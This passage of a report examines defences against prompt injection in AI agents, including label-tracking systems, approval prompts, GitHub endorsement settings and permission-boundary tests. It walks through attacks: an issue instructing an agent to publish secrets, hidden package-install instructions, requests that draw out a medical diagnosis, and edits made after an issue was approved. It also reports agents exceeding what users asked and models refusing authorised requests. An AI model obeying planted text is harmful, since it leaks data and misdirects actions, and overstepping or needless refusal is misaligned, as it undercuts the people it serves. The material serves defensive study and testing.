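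FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible than CaMeL because the model can choose each step as it goes. The model can leave untrusted results in variables or read one, but if it reads one, the whole context takes on that variable's label.

### FIDES in Microsoft's products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses the example of an agent that sorts issues and can read and change files and post comments. A stranger files an issue that looks like a report of a failed build, but its last paragraph contains an instruction for the agent to publish a file of secrets.

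1. The tool that fetches the issue labels it untrusted and public.
2. The model obeys the last paragraph and opens the file. The framework allows this, but from then on it treats the whole run as private as well as untrusted.
3. The model tries to post the secrets. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks a person to decide.
4. If the issue had asked the agent to change a file, the framework would have refused, because that tool accepts no untrusted influence.

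The checks work the same way no matter how thoroughly the issue fools the model. By default, the framework is stricter than in this example and hides every untrusted result in a variable. A second model, which has no tools, then answers questions about the text. This adds a model call, and the main model has to work from summaries.

Microsoft's article is inconsistent about the comment tool. In one place it says the tool won't run while any untrusted text is in scope, but elsewhere it mentions only that the tool rejects private data. A team should test how its own setup behaves, because a tool that checks only for private data would let a stranger's text influence a public comment.

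A more serious weakness is that the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the company's developers forgot to label the tool that reads tickets, Ben's tickets would pass every check. Microsoft has asked users whether it should make "untrusted" the default instead.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes two further prototypes. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool has experimental support for FIDES. Users have to switch it on, and it covers only some of GitHub's tools. Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway that adds labels to other services.

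The gateway can label data with a list of people who may read it. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the readers of its reply are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply. So FIDES can distinguish between individual colleagues as readers.

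It is much worse at telling them apart as authors. GitHub's tool server, which supplies labels to FIDES, marks issues and files from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. The server's programming reference on pkg.go.dev shows that many of its labelling functions take a single input, whether the repository is private. Ben's issue is trusted because he wrote it in a private repository.

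In the attack where Ben proposes a correction to a help page and hidden text makes Dana's agent fetch part of the payment software, everything the agent reads counts as private and trusted if both repositories are private. Microsoft's main rule for this setting would then never apply, because it only stops an agent from posting publicly after it has read both untrusted and private data. Microsoft's sample rule for chat messages is looser still, allowing any message the agent writes in a trusted context, whoever is in the channel. That is reasonable if "trusted" means Dana wrote everything the agent read, but not if text from Ben also counts as trusted.

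### Following what a command actually does

A developer can write a rule in advance for a tool that posts comments, because it does one predictable thing. A shell, which runs typed commands, is harder to control because one short command can download a program, run it and change fifty files. The text of the command may not show any of this. Flowsh, published in November 2026 mainly by researchers at Microsoft, monitors what the command does instead of trying to predict it.

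Suppose a user asks an agent to compare published papers with a confidential project. One downloaded paper contains a hidden instruction to install a package, which would overwrite protected files and send the project's design document to an attacker. Flowsh would deal with it like this:

1. The agent calls the shell, and Flowsh starts the command in a sandbox with the label of everything the agent has read. That label already includes the untrusted paper.
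2. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every server it contacts. Flowsh adds their labels to the command's label.
3. The proxy checks each network request before sending it. If the rules forbid the request, the proxy holds it back, and the agent can ask for a person's approval to try again.
4. File changes go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh either applies them all or asks a person to accept or reject them together.
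5. Flowsh stores the final label with each changed file.

The label of a command c combines four others, using Denning's ⊕:

label(c) = agent's context ⊕ variables in the command ⊕ files opened ⊕ servers contacted

The researchers tested this with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge tasks, such as answering questions from email and then scheduling a meeting, and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. They ran each task three times. They compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and with a system that, like FIDES, tracks labels only in the agent's context and therefore has to treat every shell output as untrusted and private.

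In the first round, an ideal approver answered every request correctly. Each system had to ask about any action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox (allows everything) | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
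| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, Flowsh cut approvals 5.8-fold on the knowledge tasks and 22.5-fold on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower. Much of the Terminal-Bench loss probably comes from how Flowsh handles processes rather than from labels. It completed 26 fewer runs than the lax sandbox, and 21 of its failures happened because it ends every process when a command finishes, even when the task needs something like a server to keep running.

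In the second round, nobody was available to approve anything, so Flowsh and the context-only system blocked whatever they couldn't guarantee. The sandboxes applied their fixed rules.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
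| Labels on the agent's context only | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

The attacks came from 19 cases based on the knowledge tasks. The researchers assumed that once the planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. The zero success rate therefore doesn't depend on the model resisting injection, so it is stronger evidence than a low success rate in an ordinary attack test.

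Completion rates varied widely between tasks. Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data. With the ideal approver, it completed 21 of those 27, with about 2.5 approvals per completed task. Ava's assistant reads customers' tickets and payroll files, so the company should expect results closer to those for untrusted and private data than to the averages.

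Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer than the lax sandbox to complete a task and used 17% to 55% more tokens. A single shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, instead of less than 0.1 seconds.

In eleven of the 19 attack cases, the attacker tried to overwrite protected files, and in the other eight, to send private data out. No case involved an attempt to slant a report. The rules let untrusted text influence any file in the task's folder except the protected ones, so a ticket written by an attacker could still distort a summary that the agent saves there for Ava.

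The tests used trusted and untrusted as the only integrity labels, but Flowsh accepts any labels that it can compare and combine. A company could use sets of authors, combine them by union, and allow a change to file p only if:

authors(c) ⊆ the people who may change p

This applies the permission rule to files. Identifying authors accurately would be difficult. Flowsh gives one label to everything a command downloads from a server, so tickets fetched that way would all have the same label, whoever wrote them. It also monitors only what the agent does, so a file that Ben edits in an ordinary program could keep its old label.

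### Working out the influence afterwards

The systems described so far treat everything the model has read as a possible influence on its actions. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, April 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to identify the text that actually influenced them. It examines logs after a run has finished, so it can't block anything, but it could help an investigator find out whose text led to a payment.

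NeuroTaint first builds a graph of everything the agent read, saved and did. If an agent saves a note on Monday and uses it on Thursday, the graph connects the two sessions. For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint then looks for traces of earlier text in the action's contents:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the text when the agent first read it.
2. It looks for sequences of characters that the text and the action share.
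3. It compares their meanings, which can catch a paraphrase.
4. It compares the action with short pieces of the text, in case one relevant sentence sits in a long document.

If all of these fail, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the text had contained nothing relevant. This step is meant to catch implicit flows, such as a payment prompted by Ben's complaint.

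Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from an outside source was meant to influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. Of the 13 it missed, 10 depended on a similarity in meaning, often after several rounds of paraphrasing, and in 3 the text only changed the agent's decision. The audit averaged a quarter of a second per step.

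A larger share of the alarms would be false in real logs than in the test, because outside text probably influences far fewer than half of all sensitive actions. Suppose a company audits 10,000 actions and improper influence affected 100 of them. At the same error rates, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of the 100 and raise about 790 false alarms. The number of false alarms might be lower, since most of those in the test came from scenarios designed to be confusing. A second model can also review the alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 did so, it removed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 correct ones.

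The share of influences that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Opus 4.6 ran the agents instead of the small model used in the main test. This was partly because Opus 4.6 ignored some of the planted text, which left no influence to find. The scenarios are labeled with the influence that was supposed to occur, whether or not it did, so the lower figure doesn't distinguish planted text the model ignored from influences NeuroTaint missed.

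NeuroTaint also tests what the agent would have done by neutralising one source at a time, so repeated complaints could make its results misleading in the way Xu and colleagues described.

Cai and colleagues' comparison of NeuroTaint with FIDES is unfair to FIDES. They report that NeuroTaint did far better, and that FIDES missed 92 of the 200 influences and raised 106 false alarms. But their version of FIDES raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 misses and suggests that it wasn't recognising the tools there. They also say that FIDES can't detect when text changes a decision without being copied. In Microsoft's design, however, any untrusted text the model reads affects the label of every later action, whether or not the model copies it.

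### When someone talks an agent into disclosure

If Ava's assistant answers messages from colleagues, Ben can ask it for something that seems harmless instead of planting instructions. Shim and colleagues devised three requests of this kind. In their main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's medical diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants to learn it.

- Emily shares a page for coordinating Mark's care, with a section left blank for Jane. The agent fills it in.
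- Emily shares a list of true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves are the true ones.
- Emily asks by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks for the details. The agent doesn't connect the two.

The researchers tried these attacks on an agent instructed to check the identity of anyone requesting information, ask the data's owner for consent, and wait for an answer. Earlier attacks had extracted no more than 3% of the private items from this agent. The new ones extracted much more, because the agent didn't recognise them as requests for information and so never started the procedure.

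Their own defence, FlowSeal, takes the decision to check away from the agent:

1. The company registers private records, with the owner of each and the people who may receive it.
2. Software intercepts every tool call and keeps a list of the registered records that the agent has read.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the software looks at the recipient. It allows trusted recipients and refuses blocked ones.
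4. For anyone else, a separate model compares the private records with the proposed output and answers only "safe" or "blocked". It doesn't see the conversation, so Emily can't persuade it that the task is routine.
5. If it blocks the output, the agent can ask the owner for consent.

| Request | Private items leaked with consent instructions only | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
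| Delete the false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items across all eight attacks tested. The researchers prove that private data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model makes a mistake. This guarantee is weaker than a fixed rule's because it depends on a language model's judgement, and its main weakness is paraphrased secrets. Without the separate model, the software would have to allow everything for unknown recipients or refuse everything. Allowing everything raised the leak rate for the shared-page request to 24.9%, and when the software refused everything, the agent completed no harmless tasks.

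With the model in place, FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of the other defences completed 75.9% but leaked between 13% and 55% of private items under the three new requests. FlowSeal also made each run about 37% slower than it was with no defence.

FlowSeal's largest drawback is that it often withholds information that should be shared. In another test, where the owner would consent whenever asked, its agent shared the information in only 32.7% of cases, compared with between 61% and 86% for the other defences. This seems to be mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. A company should weigh the low leak rates against the risk that staff who can't get information they are entitled to may find another way to share it.

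A company should also check how far consent extends. Shim and colleagues define consent as covering particular records, but also as making the recipient trusted, and the software always allows writes to trusted recipients. If a developer followed the second part literally, one approved disclosure to Ben could open every other record to him.

Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their tests, and FlowSeal doesn't record who influenced an action. FlowSeal could stop Ben from learning Ava's salary, but it has no rule to stop his ticket from causing a payment.

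### How the systems compare

None of these systems, as tested or released, checks whether everyone who influenced an action is allowed to perform it, which Conflux's permission rule requires.

| System | What it tracks | Where it decides | Measured cost | Does it separate one employee from another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub integrity filtering | The author's standing in the project and whether a maintainer merged the text | In a gateway, before the model reads the text | None reported | In private repositories, only through a block list |
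| CaMeL | The source and permitted readers of each value | In an interpreter, before each tool call | 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84% with no defence | Only if the company's labels and rules name people |
| FIDES in Microsoft's products | Trust level and confidentiality, in some cases with a list of readers | In software around each tool call | None reported for the products | As readers, where labels list them; not as authors |
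| Flowsh | Trust level and permitted readers of files, servers and the agent's context | Before a request leaves or a file change takes effect | 8 to 10 points fewer tasks completed with an ideal approver, 16 to 35 points fewer with none; 17% to 34% more time | Not as authors in the tests, but it accepts other labels |
| NeuroTaint | Which earlier text influenced an action | After the run, without blocking | 13 of 200 influences missed and 16 false alarms; a quarter of a second per step | Only if the log records who wrote each source |
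| FlowSeal | Which private records the agent has read and who may receive them | Before each write or share | 37% more time; about two-thirds of consented disclosures failed | As recipients, but not as authors |

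## Asking people to approve actions and trust summaries

Suppose Ben warns in a ticket that a supplier will stop deliveries unless the company pays today. Under the permission rule, Ava's assistant can't make the payment once it has read the ticket, even if Ava would want it to. A company with strict rules therefore needs a way to make exceptions, but if the process is careless, Ben regains the influence that the rule took away.

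### Three kinds of exception

Ava can approve one action, such as a specific payment to a specific account. She can endorse content, such as Ben's ticket, so that the software treats it as if she had written it. Or she can release data to someone who couldn't otherwise read it, which security researchers call declassification. For example, she might send the payroll total to an outside accountant.

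| Exception | What it covers | Who can properly grant it | What can go wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | One action, once | Someone who may perform it | The details change before it runs |
| Endorse content | Every later action that the text influences | Someone who may perform those actions | The text changes |
| Release data | A copy for a new reader | Someone who may disclose the data | Nobody can take the copy back |

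Software should treat endorsing a text and approving an action as separate decisions, because endorsing a text has much wider effects than approving one payment. *Flowsh* does this for files. If a person approves a change that untrusted text influenced, the changed file still carries the untrusted label.

In the design by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, consent can't supply a missing permission, so Ava's click alone would not release the payment while Ben was still listed as an influencing principal. However, an endorsement can change the recorded authors. If Ava took responsibility for Ben's claim, the software could check her permissions instead of his, and she is allowed to approve payments.

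### How well people judge approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic launched auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By August, the acceptance rate was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

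A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will accept 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they evidently read some requests closely, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

The stronger evidence is an experiment that Anthropic describes in the August article. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its own classifier, and the testers had less to lose than Dana would because the code wasn't theirs. Even so, approval prompts are a poor final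 safeguard if people accept about six in seven clearly dangerous commands.

The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But in the earlier article, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

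The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the tools return. This makes it hard for planted text to influence its decision, but it also means the classifier can't determine whether Ben's ticket led to a payment. It might still block the payment because Ava never asked for one.

Non-programmers also approve many actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which most of these participants approved and many users would welcome. Excluding that call, they still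 approved 32%.

Another group in the same experiment first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who decided on everything, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Including the actions that their rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead.

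Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't by itself make them judge the remaining ones better. This matters for systems such as Flowsh, which needed far fewer approvals than a lax sandbox in one test. That test assumed an approver who always answered correctly.

Treating repeated approval as a lasting preference is also risky. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that a string of approvals may reflect fatigue, and they recommend letting people refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. If Ava refuses a payment to one account, she probably doesn't want the assistant to try another account.

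### What a prompt has to show

Some harmful approval requests look fine even to a careful reader. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name is ordinary. The user can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

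The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
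| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the two fullest screens each had 7 harmful approvals out of 30.

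A company would probably get worse results, because harmful requests rarely make up half of what real approvers see. Approvers also need the statement of the consequence to be correct. The software that produces it recognised 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, so approvers would never have seen some of them.

Many approval prompts show users less than they could. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 problem reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt told them too little, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The administrator in the ServiceNow experiment would have had a similar problem, because a prompt about updating a ticket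 might not have shown that the update contained restricted text from another ticket.

The agent must also be unable to skip the approval step. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) added approvals for changes that agents suggest to issues, such as new labels, and called these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can make the change directly instead of suggesting it. An auditor who finds an approval button should check whether the action fails without approval.

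### How GitHub lets people endorse text

Maintainers can let a particular contribution through GitHub's integrity filter, even if its author is below the workflow's minimum trust level. GitHub provides several settings for adjusting what the filter hides:

- Trusted users: everything they write counts as at least "approved", as a collaborator's text does.
- Approval labels: an issue or pull request with one of these labels counts as at least approved.
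- Approving reactions: a thumbs-up or heart from a qualified person does the same, and also works on single comments. A team has to switch this feature on.
- Refusal labels and disapproving reactions: these lower an item to the level "none" by default.
- Blocked users: no agent covered by the filter sees anything they write.

Blocking overrides every other setting. A refusal label overrides the trusted-user setting and approval labels. A disapproving reaction overrides both of these and any approving reactions. If none of these settings applies, the item keeps its original level.

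It is unclear which takes precedence when an issue has both a refusal label and a thumbs-up. The order of precedence that GitHub Next published includes reactions but not refusal labels, while GitHub's reference page lists refusal labels but not reactions. A team that uses both should test the combination. Lowering an item to "none" hides it only from workflows with a higher minimum, so a workflow that accepts items from everyone except blocked users will still read it.

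Reactions are a risky way to endorse text because people already use them for other things, such as giving a bug report a thumbs-up to say "this happened to me too". According to GitHub, reactions from any owner, member or collaborator count by default. If Ben is a collaborator on a public project, his thumbs-up can let an agent that merges code read a stranger's issue, even though Ben isn't allowed to merge code himself. A label with an explicit name, such as "safe for agent", is harder to apply by accident, but the company still has to check who can add it.

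### When someone edits an endorsed issue

Consider an outsider who reports a bug in a public project whose agent reads only approved text.

| Time | Event | Level of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The outsider opens the issue | Below approved, so the agent can't see it |
| Monday, 10:00 | Dana reads it and adds the approval label | Approved |
| Tuesday | The outsider adds a paragraph with instructions for the agent | Still approved, under GitHub's published rules |
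| Thursday | The agent starts work and fetches the issue | The agent receives the new paragraph |

The endorsement appears to still apply after the edit. When the agent fetches the issue, GitHub calculates the level using the author and labels. Editing an issue doesn't remove its labels, and none of the published steps compares the current text with the text that Dana read. GitHub doesn't discuss this case directly, so a team should check the behavior in a test repository before relying on it.

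GitHub's security scanner, CodeQL, flags workflows with the same problem, in which somebody can change a branch after a person has approved or labelled it. GitHub recommends that the approved job use a fixed version of the code, such as a commit identified by its hash, which is calculated from the commit's contents. Merged code is safer than a labelled issue in this respect because a commit can't change after someone has merged it.

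Claude Code Action, which runs Claude inside GitHub workflows, has a rule that addresses part of the problem. According to CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, it is meant to leave out comments created or edited after the event that authorised the run. That works if Dana's label itself starts the agent. In the example above, though, Thursday's run starts two days after the edit, so the cutoff has to be the moment of endorsement, because a cutoff at the start of the run would let the new paragraph through.

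A more reliable method is to save a hash of exactly what Dana endorsed:

endorsement is valid ⇔ hash(text now) = hash(text endorsed)

The hash should cover the title and any text that the web page doesn't display, and Dana should see all of it before she decides. Until GitHub offers this, a team can run a small automated job that removes the approval label whenever somebody edits the issue. If somebody edits the issue just before the agent starts, the agent could still read the edited text before the job removes the label.

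### Releasing data and separating duties

Ava's payroll total raises a different problem. The accountant isn't on the list of people who may read the payroll file, so the reader rule would block the email even though Ava has good reason to send it. Robust declassification allows such releases on one condition, which is that untrusted influence must not decide what is released. *Flowsh* puts it into practice by allowing data to leave if either of two things is true:

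release allowed ⇔ the recipient may read the data, or nothing untrusted influenced the release

If Ava asks the assistant to email the total and it has read only her request and her payroll file, the email can go out. If it has also read a ticket in which Ben says the accountant needs everyone's individual salaries, the software should stop and ask her. Ben might not see the salaries himself, but he would have helped choose what someone else received.

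A company that tracks names could replace "nothing untrusted" with a stricter condition, that everyone who influenced the release may disclose the data.

Businesses had rules for this kind of problem long before AI. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, describes how companies protect their accounts from fraud and error. Staff may change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent. Companies also divide a transaction among several people, which Clark and Wilson called separation of duty. In a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who wants to fake a purchase needs help from the others.

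An AI assistant can undo this separation without changing anyone's permissions. Suppose it drafts the order, matches the delivery note, enters the invoice and prepares the payment, all after reading Ben's ticket. Ben's text may have influenced all four steps, even though they are recorded separately, and Ava's approval is the only independent check left. The company could restore some of the separation by running the steps in separate contexts and getting the delivery record from warehouse staff rather than the assistant.

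Clark and Wilson also applied separation of duty to programs by barring anyone who certifies a program as safe for protected records from running it. They required any program that accepts unchecked input to turn it into valid data or reject it. Limiting the support agent to a fixed answer, such as "possible duplicate: yes or no", applies this input rule on a small scale.

### Who may approve

These requirements lead to a rule for who may approve an action that the permission rule has blocked. Let v be the approver, a the action, and C the people whose text influenced it:

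v may approve a ⇔ P(v, a), and v sees what a will do, and v sees who is in C

If any of the conditions is dropped, an action that should be stopped can be approved. Without P(v, a), Ben could approve a payment that his own ticket prompted. If Ava can't see the real effect, she may approve an ordinary-looking file that contains the full invoices. If she can't see who is in C, she may assume the assistant found the payment in the company's records and not think to ask Ben how he knows about it.

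The software must then run exactly the action that Ava saw. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's system issues a certificate tied to the action, the people who influenced it and the current permissions, and checks it again just before the action runs. If the payee changes after Ava clicks, the certificate no longer matches and the payment fails.

Ava will usually be in C, because she made the request. That's acceptable for everyday payments. For large ones, the company can require a second approver who isn't in C, which restores Clark and Wilson's separation of duty.

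A good prompt for the urgent payment would show the amount, the supplier, the account number, and whether the account matches the one on file. It would also show that the request came from a ticket by Ben, who isn't allowed to approve payments, and link to the ticket. Ava could check all this in under a minute, but not fifty times a day. The software should therefore let through payments that only she influenced, and prompt her only when somebody in C lacks permission.

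### Summaries that show who influenced them

When Ava reads a summary and makes the payment herself, no rule blocks the payment and no approval prompt appears, so the summary has to include the information a good prompt would have shown her. If it lists "late deliveries (three tickets, all by Ben)", with a link to each ticket, she can see that she has one person's complaint rather than three independent reports.

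The names should come from the company's records, because planted text could persuade the model to credit Ben's complaint to Dana. Software could produce such a summary as follows:

1. It gives each ticket a number and stores the author's name separately.
2. The model writes the summary and attaches ticket numbers to each claim.
3. The software rejects any number that doesn't exist, looks up the authors of the rest and adds their names and links.
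4. It marks a claim if all the tickets behind it have one author and that author may not take the decision at stake.
5. At the end, it lists everyone else whose text the model read, along with the tickets that the summary didn't cite.

The last step matters because the tickets that support a claim aren't always the ones that influenced it. This step also shows Ava where to look for a ticket from Dana that defends the supplier. The same method would reveal that a "key takeaway" from a meeting came from one person who made the point at both the start and the end.

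These marks could lead Ava to wrongly dismiss a claim, since a junior employee may be the only person who noticed a fault. The wording should therefore state the fact, "one author", without calling the claim unreliable. Ben can also get around the mark by persuading two colleagues to file the same complaint. If most claims carry a mark, Ava will probably stop noticing the marks, as people do with approval prompts.

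Readers need help noticing attacks. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent helping participants choose a job candidate. Across all nine tasks, only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because they took a warning as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted people and were easy to check. A small grey note under a summary has neither quality, but a mark that opens the original ticket with one click is at least easy to check.

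In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw more of an action's history approved fewer harmful requests. This is the closest evidence that marks like these would change decisions, but the experiment used approval prompts instead of summaries, and it varied what people knew about files and earlier steps, not whether they saw authors' names. The marks are worth trying, but a company should measure their effect on its own managers, for example by giving half of them the marked version and comparing what they approve.

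## Testing whether the permission boundary holds

A company that has cut permissions, added rules and set up approvals still has to test whether they work. A permission boundary should hold even if the assistant obeys every planted instruction. Counting how often it obeys them doesn't test the boundary, because the count measures the model's resistance to particular wording.

### The paired-account test

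An auditor can detect a defence that sees only text by submitting the same note from two accounts with different permissions, because such a defence must treat both submissions the same way.

1. Create test accounts at each access level: a support clerk, an engineer, two finance managers, and a customer who has only an email address.
2. Choose a marker action, a harmless action that only senior accounts may cause. A one-penny payment to a bank account the company owns works well, because it goes through the same check as a real payment. An invented "test" action with its own permission would not.
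3. Have one finance manager put a note in a ticket asking for the payment. The note should contain no names.
4. From the other finance manager's session, ask the assistant to deal with the ticket. Look for the payment in the bank's records, since the assistant's reply may be wrong.
5. Delete the ticket, reverse the payment and clear the assistant's memory. Then have the support clerk post exactly the same note, and repeat step 4 from the same finance manager's session.
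6. Do the same for direct requests, and for every amplifying path on the map.

| Finance manager's note | Clerk's note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | No payment | The system takes account of who wrote the note |
| Payment | Payment | The clerk can borrow the finance manager's authority |
| No payment | No payment | The system filters the text, or the assistant can't pay anyone |
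| No payment | Payment | Chance, or somebody has set the permissions wrongly |

One pair isn't enough, because a model's behavior varies between runs. Suppose a system ignores authorship and pays with probability p. It passes a pair by luck with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. It passes five independent pairs with probability at most 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, turned this idea into a benchmark of 135 pairs. In each pair, one fact about the user or the author changes, and the same request should go ahead in one half and fail in the other. A model that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. In April and May 2026, they tested ten models:

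| What the model or system had | Pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|
| The text alone | 5.8% |
| Labels for each source and a list of permissions | 49% |
| The same, plus software that blocks every unauthorised call | 63% |

The 5.8% is due to chance, since the model couldn't distinguish the two halves. The remaining failures in the last row are authorised requests that the model didn't carry out. Siu and colleagues examined failures on authorised requests and found that in 22% of them, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive, without mentioning permissions. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should expect some failures in the finance manager's half that are unrelated to the permission check.

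### Giving the attacker control of the model

When the clerk's note fails, the auditor needs to know what stopped it. The boundary worked if the model proposed a payment and the software refused it. If the model never proposed one, the boundary wasn't tested, and a note with different wording might succeed.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separated a model's attempt to make a tool call from the call's execution by recording the call and submitting it unchanged under several sets of permissions. After reading planted text, five small models made 2,054 calls outside their assigned tasks. With broad permissions, 1,649 of them ran. With permissions limited to the task, none did. The other 405 failed even under broad permissions, so counting every failed call as stopped by the narrower permissions would have overstated their effect.

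The full-control test goes further. Instead of relying on the model to make a bad decision, it lets the attacker choose everything the model outputs once untrusted text reaches it, as in the *Flowsh* attack cases. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker this control over any helper model that reads the text. The attacker doesn't control the surrounding software, which still checks every action.

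The researchers used this test to compare three defences for agents that operate a web browser. Attacks succeeded 53% to 73% of the time against a defence that checks only data moving between websites. They succeeded 5% to 7% of the time against one that hides untrusted text from the main model but lets a helper model pass back short values, which the attacker could falsify. No attacks succeeded against the researchers' own system, which also tracks where those values go.

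To run the test, a developer replaces the model with a short script and leaves everything else in place:

1. The session reads the clerk's ticket through the normal connector, so that the software attaches its usual labels.
2. The script then requests the marker payment.
3. It tries indirect routes too. It asks another agent to pay, saves a note and pays from a later session, and changes the payee after somebody has approved the payment.
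4. The developer switches off the permission check in a test copy and repeats the attempts. The payments should now go through.
5. With the check back on, the script requests the same payment after reading a finance manager's ticket. This one should succeed.

Step 4 guards against a test that can't fail. If the payment tool is broken, every attack fails and the boundary appears to hold whether or not it does. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt apply a similar standard to their formal checks. They weaken one rule at a time, and if no such change breaks a security property, they don't count that property as evidence that the rules work.

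A fixed rule produces the same result for the same call every time, so a few runs of each route are enough. These runs can still miss problems in untested routes and errors in the labels. If the ticket connector records the clerk's ticket as a finance manager's, the software will apply the rule as designed, but to the manager instead of the clerk. The auditor should plant items by known authors in every source and inspect their labels directly.

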